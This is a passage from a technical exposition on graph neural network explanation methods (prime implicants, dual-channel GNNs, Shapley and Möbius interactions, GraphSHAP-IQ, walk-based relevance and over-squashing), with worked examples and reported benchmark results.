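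Counting rules have the same problem. Suppose a classifier outputs yes if a graph has at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and a graph has 60 red and 40 blue. A single red node is a minimal explanation, just as it would be for the rule "the graph has a red node". A prime implicant consists of 40 red nodes, because the output must stay yes even when all the blue nodes are added. There are over four quadrillion ways to choose those 40, all equally valid.

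Finding prime implicants is also intractable in general. An edge cover is easy to construct if we know the rule, but an explainer normally has only the trained model and has to run it on subgraphs. Checking one candidate that leaves out 50 edges can require running the model on all $2^{50}$ (about a quadrillion) subgraphs that contain it.

Even a prime implicant can be unfaithful. If the rule is "the graph has an edge" and the graph has several, any single edge is a prime implicant, but deleting it doesn't change the prediction. A one-edge explanation therefore has zero necessity, and so zero faithfulness.

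The four researchers proved a general version of this. An explanation is fully sufficient exactly when it contains a prime implicant, and it has some necessity exactly when it overlaps with every prime implicant in the graph. For the rule "the graph has an edge", an explanation with any necessity must include every edge. In a molecule with two NO₂ groups, either of which is enough for the label, it must include at least part of both. A user may want either a smallest sufficient reason or a list of all sufficient reasons.

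### How far the assumptions hold

Trained models do not meet the conditions of these proofs because they make mistakes. GSAT also gives edges intermediate scores and lets information from outside the explanation reach its predictor.

The assumption that the predictor applies the true rule to any fragment is especially important. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) showed that, without it, the selector in a self-explainable GNN can pass the label to the predictor in code. The selector can do this because it runs on the whole graph and can work out the label itself. Suppose the task is again to compare the numbers of red and blue nodes, and every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The selector can choose the green node whenever red is at least as common as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The predictor then only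 has to learn which colour goes with which label. The model is always right, but its explanation is a single node that has nothing to do with the task. Azzolin and colleagues proved that GSAT and four other models can reach the lowest possible loss this way.

This also happens in ordinary training, though not always. The researchers trained several models without steering them towards irrelevant explanations, but with settings that favoured small explanations. SMGNN, which combines a selector like GSAT's with a direct size penalty, reached 99 per cent accuracy on the coloured-node task while highlighting green and violet nodes. On images of digits converted to graphs, it reached 87 per cent accuracy while highlighting background pixels, whereas GSAT highlighted the digits.

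To detect such cases, the researchers turned the condition for a prime implicant into a test that adds parts of the remaining graph to an explanation and checks whether the model's prediction changes. Trying every combination would take too long, so they limited the test to 50 attempts per explanation. On the digits, it rejected over 99 per cent of SMGNN's explanations and 2 per cent of GSAT's.

They also tried it on models they had deliberately trained to give irrelevant explanations. On the coloured nodes it detected only about half of these, although a test that just removed random edges detected at most 11 per cent. Passing 50 attempts is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is sufficient. Failing is not conclusive either, since a model may change its prediction simply because an altered graph is unlike anything in its training data.

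Post-hoc explainers are less exposed to this kind of code. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, found that the information-theoretic goal behind many of them still allows it. If an explainer only has to find a subgraph from which the label can be inferred, a subgraph that merely signals the label is an optimal answer. In practice, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer run the original model on the subgraph and compare predictions, and because that model is fixed, it cannot learn a code. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier work had justified this step as a computational shortcut without noticing that it also prevents such codes.

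It is less certain that the theorems on minimal explanations apply to post-hoc methods. The paper that presents them argues that they should apply to many such methods, including GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, because these also look for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction, but it does not prove this. The example also changes for GNNExplainer, which masks edges but keeps all the nodes, so a node that loses its last edge still counts in the readout. The smallest set of edges that preserves "every node has an edge" is then an edge cover, and the two rules do get different explanations.

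The general problem remains, however, for the rules "the graph has an edge" and "the graph has an edge but no triangle". On any graph that satisfies both, a single edge is enough to preserve the label under either rule, with or without the other nodes. Prime implicants do not separate the two rules on such graphs either, because a graph without triangles has no subgraph that contains one.

### When several motifs can produce the label

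Subgraph explanations are well suited to rules about motifs, but even for these rules an explainer can fail if it examines only one neighbourhood at a time. Many labels have more than one possible cause. Huang and colleagues, for example, treat two motifs, the NO₂ and NH₂ groups, as possible causes of mutagenicity.

An $r$-local explainer includes or excludes each node based only on the part of the graph within $r$ hops of that node. For graph-level tasks, PGExplainer is $r$-local, with $r$ equal to the number of message-passing layers.

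The theorem concerns random graphs in which each of several motifs is inserted or omitted independently of the others. The label is positive if at least one motif is present. The motifs are compact and lie more than $r$ hops apart, and the explanation may contain, on average, no more edges than the largest motif. Under these conditions, no $r$-local explainer is optimal if the objective gives enough weight to preserving the label.

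When a graph contains two motifs, the explainer should return one and leave out the other. A local explainer can't coordinate this choice because it decides about each motif without information about the other. If it keeps every motif, it uses up extra edges on graphs where one motif would have been enough, but if it sometimes drops a motif, it will sometimes drop the only one in the graph.

This result depends heavily on the size limit. If the explanation can include enough edges, a local explainer that reaches far enough to recognise a motif can return every motif that could have produced the label, so a user who wants to see them all does not need the explainer to choose among them.

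Huang and colleagues also proved that a combination of local explainers can be optimal if something with access to the whole graph chooses between them. They built K-FactExplainer on this idea. It trains $k$ small networks, each of which scores edges as PGExplainer does, and one further network that receives the vectors of all the nodes and gives each of the $k$ a weight:

$$\bar\omega_{ij}=\sum_{t=1}^{k}p_t\,\omega_{ij}^{(t)}.$$

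Here $\omega_{ij}^{(t)}$ is network $t$'s score for the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$. The weights $p_t$ add up to 1 and depend on the graph, so the same NO₂ group can get different scores in two molecules that differ only far from that group.

The evaluation measured how well the scores separated motif edges from all other edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On mutagenicity, PGExplainer scored 0.84 and K-FactExplainer 0.92, but PGExplainer's results had a standard deviation of 0.16 between runs. With one, two, three and ten networks, K-FactExplainer scored 0.77, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.92. The theory implies that two networks should be enough for two motifs of this size, so the rise beyond two networks suggests another cause.

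On a node-level benchmark, which the theorem does not cover, the score also rose with the number of networks, from 0.85 with one to 0.95 with 60. The rise disappeared when the researchers gave the model under study vectors of 80 numbers instead of 20. They concluded that extra networks also compensate for information the model loses when it compresses a neighbourhood into a short vector. This may explain some of the improvement on mutagenicity.

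### Adding a rule beside the subgraph

K-FactExplainer still returns a subgraph, which is a poor way to express a rule about counts. The authors of *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* therefore proposed to keep subgraphs for motifs and state the rest of the reason in another form. Their dual-channel GNN combines two models:

$$g(G)=\mathrm{aggr}\big(g_1(G),\,g_2(G)\big),\qquad g_2(G)=\sigma\Big(W\sum_{u\in V}x_u\Big).$$

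The subgraph channel $g_1$ is an ordinary self-explainable GNN, such as GSAT or SMGNN. The rule channel $g_2$ ignores the edges. It sums the features of all the nodes, multiplies the sums by a weight matrix $W$, and applies a sigmoid $\sigma$, which turns each result into a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the weights towards zero, so that the few that stay large can be read as a rule.

The combiner, aggr, is a small neural network that also shows how much it relies on each channel. The two channels train separately for 20 rounds and then together. During training, the channels' outputs move gradually towards 0 or 1, which keeps the combiner from exploiting small differences in confidence that a reader of the rule would not see. Without this shift, the rule channel no longer learned the right threshold on one of the synthetic tasks below. A plain multilayer perceptron in place of the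 combiner was 99 per cent accurate but did not show which channel it used.

The researchers tested the design on three synthetic tasks with known rules. In RedBlueNodes, the model must predict whether a graph has at least as many red nodes as blue ones. In TopoFeature, a graph is positive if it contains a cycle and at least two red nodes. In GOODMotif, each graph consists of a larger base, such as a ladder or a tree, with one of three motifs attached (a house, a five-node ring or a crane-like shape). The model must name the motif.

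The table gives accuracy in per cent for SMGNN. "Without subgraph" and "without rule" refer to the trained dual-channel model with one channel set to zero.

| Task | Plain SMGNN | Dual-channel | Without subgraph | Without rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes | 99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| TopoFeature | 95 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| GOODMotif | 93 | 93 | 34 | 93 |

The model relied on the rule channel for the count, the subgraph channel for the motif, and both channels when the task needed both. Removing a channel it needed reduced accuracy to about chance. Results with GSAT were similar.

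The rules were also readable. For RedBlueNodes, the weights for the two colours were equal and opposite, which means "at least as many red as blue". For TopoFeature, the rule channel switched on at an average of 1.23 red nodes, which means two or more, since nodes come in whole numbers. The subgraph channel could then focus on the cycle, and its explanations became sparser.

The explanations also became more faithful. The researchers randomly shuffled the explanation scores and divided the faithfulness of the shuffled explanation by that of the original. A ratio near 1 means the original is no better than the shuffled version. On TopoFeature, the ratio fell from 0.65 for plain SMGNN to 0.04 for the dual-channel version. On GOODMotif, it was 1.00 for both, even though this is a pure motif task, for which the theory favours subgraph explanations.

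Differences in accuracy were larger on graphs unlike the training data. For RedBlueNodes and TopoFeature, the researchers first increased the number of nodes to 250, whereas the training graphs had at most 100 and 80, respectively. They then changed how they generated the random edges. For GOODMotif, they used two existing test sets with different bases.

| Task and change | Plain SMGNN | Dual-channel SMGNN |
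|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes, larger graphs | 97 | 99 |
| RedBlueNodes, different edges | 85 | 100 |
| TopoFeature, larger graphs | 55 | 93 |
| TopoFeature, different edges | 75 | 98 |
| GOODMotif, one set of new bases | 65 | 82 |
| GOODMotif, another set of new bases | 62 | 43 |

The gains on RedBlueNodes make sense because a rule that compares two totals holds regardless of how many nodes there are or how they are connected. With GSAT, the gains were smaller, and accuracy on TopoFeature with different edges fell from 87 to 86 per cent.

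On GOODMotif, the dual-channel model used only its subgraph channel, so the rule cannot easily explain either the rise to 82 or the fall to 43. The researchers attribute the fall to the general instability of models not specially trained for unfamiliar graphs.

On five real datasets, the dual-channel models performed within one or two points of the plain ones. They mostly used the subgraph channel for mutagenicity, for predicting which compounds enter the brain, and for recognising digits. The models built with GSAT and SMGNN relied on the rule channel for sentence sentiment and for activity against HIV.

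For the HIV dataset, the researchers gave each node an extra feature with the value 1, so that the sum of this feature is the number of atoms, and strongly penalised complexity in both channels. Plain SMGNN reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 68. The dual-channel version reached 99 in the nine runs out of ten that used the rule channel. It did so mainly by checking whether a compound had more than about 14 atoms, a very simple rule that no highlighted group of atoms could have made clear.

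The rule channel can explain only some of the decisions that subgraphs explain badly. It works on totals of node features, so it cannot express "every node has an edge" or "two nodes lie more than 20 hops apart". The four researchers describe the linear rule as a baseline and recommend more advanced channels. Papers such as *On Logic-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* aim for explicit logical rules. RedBlueNodes depends on every node in the graph but not on interactions between them, much like a molecule's mass.

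## How distant nodes interact in a graph-level prediction

A count of red nodes depends on every node in a graph, but each node adds to it regardless of the others. Other graph-level outputs depend on which nodes occur together. To tell the two kinds apart, we have to measure joint effects, and a path of four nodes is large enough to show how:

1 — 2 — 3 — 4

Every node has one feature, with the value 1, and we blank a node by setting its feature to 0. The model has no message-passing layers. It only has a simple deep readout, which adds up the features and squares the sum:

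$$y=(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)^2=\sum_i x_i^2+2\sum_{i<j}x_ix_j.$$

The output is 16. Each of the four nodes contributes 1 by itself, and each of the six pairs contributes 2, so 12 of the 16 units come from pairs. One of those pairs is nodes 1 and 4, which are three hops apart.

### Why a graph-level output needs second derivatives

A derivative measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. A node-level model has an output $y_u$ for every node $u$, so the derivatives $\partial y_u/\partial x_v$ form a table with a row and a column for each node. This table, the Jacobian, shows how much each node influences every other.

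A graph-level model has one output, so its Jacobian is a single row with one number per node. In the example, that number is 8 for every node. The model $y=8(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)$ has the same first derivatives, although none of its nodes affects what another contributes.

The second derivative $\partial^2 y/\partial x_u\partial x_v$ measures how much the effect of node $u$ on the output changes when node $v$ changes. It is 2 for every pair in the squared model and 0 in the linear one. The Hessian, the matrix of these second derivatives, therefore measures how pairs of nodes interact in a graph-level output, much as the Jacobian measures how one node affects another's output in a node-level task.

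### Two formulas for range

Bamberger and colleagues derived their node-level measure of range from a few requirements. They began with linear models, in which a number $L_{uv}$ gives the strength with which the output at $u$ depends on the input at $v$. The range at $u$ has to meet four conditions:

- It depends only on what $u$ receives.
- If $u$ depends on a single node $v$ with strength 1, the range is the distance $d(u,v)$.
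- The ranges of interactions that have no pair of nodes in common add up.
- Multiplying all strengths by a constant multiplies the range by the constant's absolute value.

Every linear model is a sum of single interactions. By the third condition, we can find the range of each one separately and add the results. The first removes all interactions that do not end at $u$, the fourth turns each remaining strength into a factor $|L_{uv}|$, and the second supplies the distance. Only one formula is left:

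$$\rho_u(L)=\sum_v |L_{uv}|\,d(u,v).$$

With this formula, ten interactions at a distance of one hop add up to a range of 10. To get an average instead, Bamberger and colleagues replaced the last two conditions with the requirement that ranges combine as a weighted average, which amounts to dividing by the total strength. For a nonlinear model, they use the Jacobian at the given input in place of $L$. For a graph-level output, they use the Hessian:

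$$\hat\rho_u=\frac{\sum_v\left|\frac{\partial y_u}{\partial x_v}\right|d(u,v)}{\sum_v\left|\frac{\partial y_u}{\partial x_v}\right|}\qquad\qquad\hat\eta_u=\frac{\sum_v\left|\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_u\partial x_v}\right|d(u,v)}{\sum_v\left|\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_u\partial x_v}\right|}.$$

The uniqueness proof covers only the node-level formula for linear models. The graph-level formula is an analogy.

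In the squared model, all the second derivatives equal 2, so a node's range is its average distance to all four nodes, including itself. That is 1.5 hops for each end node and 1 for each middle node. The average over the graph is 1.25 hops, even though the model passes no messages at all. (Counting each node's zero distance to itself lowers the figure. Without it, the average would be 1.67.)

The Hessian takes a lot of computation for real models, because it has an entry for every pair of nodes, every pair of features and every output. For their graph-level benchmarks, Bamberger and colleagues therefore measured the Jacobian of the node vectors just before the readout. They had found that the two measures followed similar trends on a synthetic task, and they wanted to isolate the effect of the layers before the readout. But in the squared model the Jacobian-based measure is 0, because each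 node's vector depends only on that node. A short measured range on a graph-level benchmark therefore does not rule out interactions between distant nodes in a deep readout.

Derivatives also describe only small changes. Suppose a readout computes $\max(0,\,x_1+x_4-1)$. With both features at 1, the output is 1 and the second derivative is 0 because the function is linear there. But if we set either feature to 0, the output falls to 0, so the output depends on having both. Many networks use the ReLU function, which is also piecewise linear. To detect such joint effects, we have to remove nodes completely.

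### Shapley values, Möbius interactions and Shapley interactions

Let $\nu(T)$ be the model's output when the nodes in the set $T$ keep their features and all others are blank. The Shapley value, which SubgraphX uses to score candidate subgraphs, also applies to single nodes. For node $i$ in a graph with node set $N$ and $n$ nodes, it is

$$\phi(i)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\big[\nu(T\cup\{i\})-\nu(T)\big].$$

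The Shapley value of node $i$ is the average amount it adds if we restore the nodes one at a time in random order. In the squared model, a node that joins $k$ others raises the output from $k^2$ to $(k+1)^2$, a gain of $2k+1$. The gain is 1, 3, 5 or 7 when the node comes first, second, third or fourth, so its Shapley value is the average of these, 4.

The four values add up to 16 because Shapley values always sum to the difference between the full output and the output with every node blank. The linear model $y=4(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)$ also outputs 16 and gives each node a Shapley value of 4. A user who sees only these values cannot tell that pairs of nodes account for three quarters of the output in the earlier model and none of it in the linear one.

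The Möbius interaction of a set $S$ is the part of the output that requires all the nodes in $S$ together:

$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\nu(T).$$

For node 1 alone, this is $1-0=1$. For nodes 1 and 4, it is $4-1-1+0=2$. For any three nodes, it is $9-3\cdot4+3\cdot1-0=0$, so the squared model has no three-way interactions. The Möbius interactions of all subsets of $T$ add up to $\nu(T)$. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members, so each node in the example gets 1 for itself and half of 2 from each of its three pairs.

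A graph with 30 nodes has over a billion Möbius interactions, far too many to read. Shapley interactions are a compromise. The user chooses a maximum group size $k$, and the whole output is then divided among single nodes and groups of up to $k$ nodes. With $k=1$ the result is the Shapley values, and with $k=n$ it is the Möbius interactions. For a pair, the usual starting point is the quantity

$$\Delta_{ij}(T)=\nu(T\cup\{i,j\})-\nu(T\cup\{i\})-\nu(T\cup\{j\})+\nu(T),$$

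averaged over every set $T$ of other nodes. A positive average means that the two nodes contribute more together than separately. A negative one means that they are partly redundant, as two NO₂ groups might be if either is enough to make a molecule mutagenic. In the squared model, $\Delta_{ij}$ is always 2. With $k=2$, each node gets 1 and each pair gets 2.

Explaining a prediction can require interactions among more than two nodes. Muschalik and colleagues studied a model that predicts whether a molecule contains a benzene ring. In one molecule of 21 atoms, they found that the largest positive Möbius interaction was among all six carbon atoms of the ring. If the user chooses a $k$ below six, the method has to spread that six-way effect over smaller groups, and different versions of Shapley interactions spread it differently.

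Some versions also take the edges into account. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) proposes the Myerson–Taylor index, which allows nodes to interact only within connected sets. Under the usual form of that restriction, the output for a disconnected set is the sum of the outputs for its connected pieces. Nodes 1 and 4 alone then give $1+1=2$ in the squared model instead of 4, so the pair has no interaction. The missing 2 units reappear as an interaction among all four nodes, the smallest connected set that contains both ends. The irrelevant nodes in the middle therefore share the credit, which is also a drawback of connected subgraph explanations.

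In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) computed $\Delta_{ij}$ separately for contexts of different sizes to see whether a pair matters mainly when few or many other nodes are present. For node-level outputs, they needed only to delete one node and record the change at another, just as node-level range needs only first derivatives.

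One study compared EGNN, which joined each atom or particle to its eight nearest neighbours, with Molformer, which connected every node to every other. EGNN tended to learn interactions in contexts of about eight nodes, whatever the task. Molformer was less constrained, but its errors were larger on two of the physics tasks (1.250 against 0.892, and 0.736 against 0.713), so being able to use any combination of nodes does not guarantee that a model will learn the right ones.

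### Exact interactions from receptive fields

Computing these quantities directly takes $2^n$ runs of the model, one for each subset of the graph's $n$ nodes. Muschalik and colleagues' method, GraphSHAP-IQ, needs far fewer if the model has small receptive fields and a linear readout.

To see why, suppose we give the four-node path a message-passing layer in which each node adds its neighbours' features to its own and squares the result. The readout then simply adds up the four node values:

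$$y=(x_1+x_2)^2+(x_1+x_2+x_3)^2+(x_2+x_3+x_4)^2+(x_3+x_4)^2=26.$$

No bracket contains both $x_1$ and $x_4$, so these two nodes cannot interact. The table compares this model with the earlier one.

| Möbius interactions | Squared sum, no message passing | One layer, linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| Single nodes | 1 each | 2 for end nodes, 3 for middle nodes |
| Three pairs one hop apart | 2 each | 4 each |
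| Two pairs two hops apart | 2 each | 2 each |
| One pair three hops apart | 2 | 0 |
| Total output | 16 | 26 |
| Average range in hops | 1.25 | 0.78 |

The model that passes messages has the shorter range, because its readout adds no interactions of its own.

The general argument has three steps. Let $\nu_i(T)$ be the final vector of node $i$ when only the nodes in $T$ keep their features, and let $N_i$ be the receptive field of node $i$. Blanking nodes outside the receptive field has no effect on this vector, which is the invariance theorem:

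$$\nu_i(T)=\nu_i(T\cap N_i).$$

Next, take a set $S$ that includes some node $j$ outside $N_i$. In the formula for $m(S)$, we can pair each set without $j$ with the same set plus $j$. By the theorem, the two sets give the same vector but have opposite signs in the formula, so their terms cancel. Node $i$'s vector therefore contains no joint effect of $S$.

The last step relies on the linear readout, which makes the graph's score a weighted sum of the node vectors. The score's interactions are therefore the same weighted sum of the node vectors' interactions, so the score contains no joint effect of $S$ unless $S$ fits inside at least one node's receptive field.

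GraphSHAP-IQ lists all the subsets of all the receptive fields, runs the model once on each, and computes the Möbius interactions. It then converts them to Shapley values or to Shapley interactions of any size. If $\mathcal I$ is the collection of these subsets and $n_{\max}$ is the size of the largest receptive field, the number of runs is

$$|\mathcal I|\;\le\;\sum_{i}2^{|N_i|}\;\le\;n\cdot2^{n_{\max}}.$$

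On the four-node path, the receptive fields have 12 distinct subsets, including the empty set, so the method needs 12 runs instead of 16. The saving is much greater on larger graphs because the bound grows only in proportion to $n$ if the receptive fields stay the same size. For one mutagenic molecule with 30 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 runs, while trying every set of atoms would take about 1.07 billion. In the results, the interactions within the NO₂ groups contributed more than the nitrogen atoms did alone.

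Additional layers quickly use up the saving. On the mutagenicity dataset, GraphSHAP-IQ cut the cost by a factor of roughly 100,000 with one layer, 10,000 with two and 100 with three. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, measured its cost for individual molecules from the same dataset:

| Atoms | Largest receptive field | Runs with GraphSHAP-IQ | Runs for all sets | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
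| 12 | 12 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 10 | 2,607 | 65,536 | 1.7 |
| 36 | 13 | 17,037 | 69 billion | 12.7 |
| 41 | 16 | 86,319 | 2.2 trillion | 171 |
| 47 | 17 | 286,782 | 141 trillion | 928 |

The number of runs GraphSHAP-IQ needs depends more on the size of the largest receptive field than on the size of the molecule. The 16-atom molecule needed fewer runs than the 12-atom one, in which one receptive field covered every atom and GraphSHAP-IQ saved no runs. When exact computation takes too long, the user can set GraphSHAP-IQ to ignore Möbius interactions above a certain group size.

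### Deep readouts and global connections

With a deep readout, the last step of the argument fails. In the squared model, each node's receptive field contains only that node, so GraphSHAP-IQ would run the model on the empty set and the four single nodes. It would find an interaction of 1 for each node and treat all other interactions as zero. These add up to 4, while the model's output is 16, so the 12 units from pairs would be missing.

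Such interactions also arise in trained models. In the mutagenicity experiment mentioned earlier, Muschalik and colleagues used a two-layer perceptron as the deep readout, and the Möbius interactions of that model differed substantially from those of the model with the linear readout.

The simpler explanations, which cover only single nodes and pairs, were similar for the two models and highlighted the NO₂ group in both. They were chemically sensible but missed most of the difference between the models. The experiment shows that a deep readout can create distant interactions in practice, but it doesn't measure how much a typical prediction depends on them.

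The researchers warn that many Shapley-based methods, including SubgraphX, implicitly assume that interactions outside the receptive fields are negligible. Users need to check this assumption when the model has a deep readout. If computing all $2^n$ outputs is impossible, they can do a partial check with little computation by blanking two distant groups of nodes separately and then together. The groups interact if blanking both changes the output by a different amount from the sum of the two separate changes.

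Global attention removes the reduction in model runs even if the readout is linear. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) sets out a formal equivalence between attention and message passing on a complete graph, in which every pair of nodes has an edge. The invariance theorem still holds, but every receptive field now contains all the nodes, so the theorem doesn't rule out any interactions. The collection $\mathcal I$ contains all $2^n$ sets, and the 30-atom molecule again requires over a billion runs. A virtual node has the same effect after two layers.

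A trained graph transformer may still rely on very few of its interactions, but we can no longer tell from the architecture which ones are zero.

### Estimating interactions in a graph transformer

TN-SHAP-G, the method of Heidari and Rabusseau, estimates interactions without using the model's internal structure. It runs the model on a sample of the $2^n$ sets and fits a compact surrogate model to the outputs. It then computes Shapley values and interactions from the surrogate, without running the original model again. On molecules with at most 20 atoms, where exact answers are available, the estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the true Shapley values and 0.97 with the true pairwise interactions (1 means identical direction).

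The surrogate is a tensor network with the same shape as the input graph. It has one small table of numbers per node, and the tables of neighbouring nodes share an index that can take $\chi$ values. An interaction between distant nodes has to pass through all the tables between them, so $\chi$ limits how complex the interaction can be. Heidari and Rabusseau call this an assumption of locality and note that dense long-range interactions may require a larger $\chi$ or a network of a different shape.

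Distance alone is not the difficulty. If we cut a path in two and let $a$ and $b$ be the sums of the features on either side, the squared model computes

$$(a+b)^2=a^2+2ab+b^2.$$

Each of the three terms is a function of one side multiplied by a function of the other, so an index with three values is enough at every cut, however long the path. But if ten nodes on one side each interact with a different partner on the other, the index must have at least ten values. TN-SHAP-G can therefore represent a simple rule about the whole graph with a small index, but needs a large one to represent many interactions between specific pairs of distant nodes.

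Heidari and Rabusseau also trained a four-layer graph transformer on the mutagenicity dataset and explained some of its predictions. They fitted each surrogate to 500 runs with $\chi=8$. The strongest effects were again in recognisable chemical groups, such as nitro groups and aromatic rings. Explanations of the transformer were more spread out than those of a message-passing model and included more long-range interactions.

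This is direct evidence of distant interactions in a trained graph transformer, but it is qualitative and comes from a few molecules. The researchers attribute the difference to global attention, but the transformer also has a deep readout, which could have added interactions too. They discarded surrogates that explained less than 90 per cent of the variation in the model's outputs, which may have excluded the predictions with the most complex interactions. They also warn that a surrogate can match the outputs well but give inaccurate interactions.

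For larger graphs, TN-SHAP-G groups nodes into regions, and Heidari and Rabusseau applied it this way to proteins with up to 620 nodes. To keep the computation manageable on larger graphs, they calculated pairwise interactions only for nodes joined by an edge, which leaves out the distant pairs that matter for a long-range explanation.

### Scoring walks instead of sets

Another approach is to follow information through the network's layers. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which divides a prediction among walks. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one for each stage of the computation, that describes a route information can take from the input to the readout. In a model with two message-passing layers, for example, the walk 1, 2, 3 starts with the features of node 1, passes to node 2 in the first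 layer and reaches node 3 in the second.

The method works backwards from the output. It first divides the output among the final node vectors and then divides each node's share among the nodes that sent it messages, in proportion to what each one contributed. With one number per node, the rule is

$$R_{jk\ell\ldots}=\frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'}z_{j'k}}\,R_{k\ell\ldots},$$

where $z_{jk}$ is the contribution of node $j$ to node $k$ in that layer. The older technique on which GNN-LRP builds, layer-wise relevance propagation, adds up the shares that reach a node by different routes. GNN-LRP keeps them separate, so each final score belongs to one complete walk.

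Suppose each node on the four-node path adds its neighbours' features to its own, without squaring, and the readout adds up the results. The output is 10. There are ten walks, each with a score of 1. In four of them a node passes its feature to itself, and in the other six it passes it to a neighbour.

The number of walks grows exponentially with depth, and much faster under full attention. With full attention, every sequence of $L+1$ nodes is a possible walk in an $L$-layer model, so a graph with $M$ nodes has $M^{L+1}$ walks.

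| Graph and layers | Walks with message passing | Walks with full attention |
|---|---|---|
| Path of 4 nodes, 1 layer | 10 | 16 |
| Path of 4 nodes, 2 layers | 26 | 64 |
| Ring of 30 atoms, 4 layers | 2,430 | 24.3 million |

The original GNN-LRP needs a separate pass through the network for every walk. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that adds up the scores of all the walks inside a subgraph in a single backward pass. At each layer, the method sums the scores over the subgraph's nodes before moving on, so it doesn't have to list the walks, and the amount of computation grows only linearly with depth. The paper also proposes a score that includes walks that leave the subgraph, with less weight the more often they step outside it.

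A user who doesn't have a subgraph in mind needs to find the walks with the highest scores. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) does this in polynomial time with a relative of the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of hidden states in a probabilistic model. The search is exact for walks through individual neurons and approximate for walks through nodes. The computation grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so 24.3 million possible walks are much easier to search than a billion sets of atoms. In principle, the method works on any network with a suitable rule for passing scores back through each layer. Attention complicates that rule because the attention weights depend on the input.

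But walks do not capture every interaction between nodes. In the model with one layer and a linear readout, nodes 1 and 3 interact because both contribute to node 2's value before it is squared. The relevant walks go from node 1 to node 2 and from node 3 to node 2, so neither contains both 1 and 3. In general, a walk in a message-passing model with $L$ layers spans at most $L$ hops, but two nodes $2L$ hops apart can interact even with a linear readout.

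GNN-LRP also misses interactions that arise in a deep readout, because it divides the output among the final node vectors before it traces any walks. In the squared model, where each walk is a single node, every node would get a score of 4, the same as its Shapley value. With full attention, a single step can join any two nodes, so walks can show distant pairs, but they still describe only routes through the layers.

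Walk scores can be more informative than node scores when a property depends on a whole molecule. Schnake and colleagues used explanations of SchNet, which predicts molecular properties, to choose the order for adding atoms to an empty molecule. A better explanation makes the output rise sooner, giving a higher average output. For total energy, walk scores barely improved on node scores (10.47 against 10.39). For the dipole moment, which describes how charge is distributed across the molecule, the gap was much larger (1.09 against 0.87). The researchers suggest that longer interactions may be the reason.

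Later work used walks to study what models of molecules had learned. *Peering inside the black box* (2024) applied GNN-LRP to simulation models that treat groups of atoms as single beads, where interactions among several beads are essential. Esders, Schnake and colleagues used GNN-LRP to measure how far interactions extend in *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* (2024). They took all the walks with at least a thousandth of the strongest walk's weight and recorded the greatest distance between two atoms on the same walk.

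Esders and colleagues compared atomisation energy, the energy needed to separate all the atoms in a molecule, with the dipole moment and the energies of two electron orbitals. Atomisation energy is roughly a sum over the molecule's parts, while the other properties depend on the molecule as a whole. SchNet models trained on the whole-molecule properties used longer interactions than those trained on atomisation energy. For the dipole moment, the difference was about 2 ångströms in three example molecules, which is more than the length of a typical bond. A second architecture, PaiNN, learned very similar ranges for every property except the dipole moment. Esders and colleagues suggest that PaiNN may build up the dipole moment from local charges and dipoles, so two models can predict the same graph-level property with interactions of different lengths.

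## Measurements of how far trained models reach

The number of layers and the kind of readout determine which nodes a model can combine, but how far a trained model reaches depends on the task and the training, so researchers have to measure it. Their results do not support the expectation that node-level tasks are local and graph-level tasks are long-range.

### Why distant signals fade

Too few layers leave distant nodes outside the receptive field, but adding more leads to over-squashing and over-smoothing. In a small example graph, an edge joins two hubs, and each hub also has nine leaves (nodes with no other neighbours). Each layer replaces every node's value with the average of that value and its neighbours' values.

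A signal from a leaf on one side needs three layers to reach a leaf on the other. The receiving leaf averages two values and each hub averages eleven, so the signal arrives with a weight of

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{11}\cdot\tfrac1{11}=\tfrac1{242}\approx 0.004.$$

The two ends of a four-node path are also three hops apart, but the weight between them is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13$, or about 0.056. With 99 leaves on each hub, the weight between leaves on opposite hubs would be 1 in 20,402. This is an example of over-squashing. The edge between the hubs is a bottleneck because all information from one side must pass through a single hub's vector to reach the other. Training can give some messages more weight than others, but the vector still has a fixed length.

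With many more layers, the distant leaf's weight rises towards 1/29, or 0.034. But by then all 20 nodes have almost the same value, so the model can hardly distinguish them, a problem called over-smoothing.

If every node averaged all 20 values directly, the distant leaf would have a weight of 0.05 after one layer, and attention could raise it further. In *Long Range Graph Benchmark* (2022), Dwivedi, Rampášek and colleagues trace the move to global architectures to this problem. Alon and Yahav (2021), who studied the bottleneck, made the last layer of their network fully connected, and graph transformers later used full connections throughout. Other designers add virtual nodes or extra edges. Bamberger and colleagues warn that such shortcuts can dilute the useful information in the original edges.

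Shortcuts do not guarantee that a signal arrives either. *Reachability is not enough* (2026) lists four reasons a model can lose distant information: a limited receptive field, approximations in its formula, training, and numerical computation.

### The Long Range Graph Benchmark

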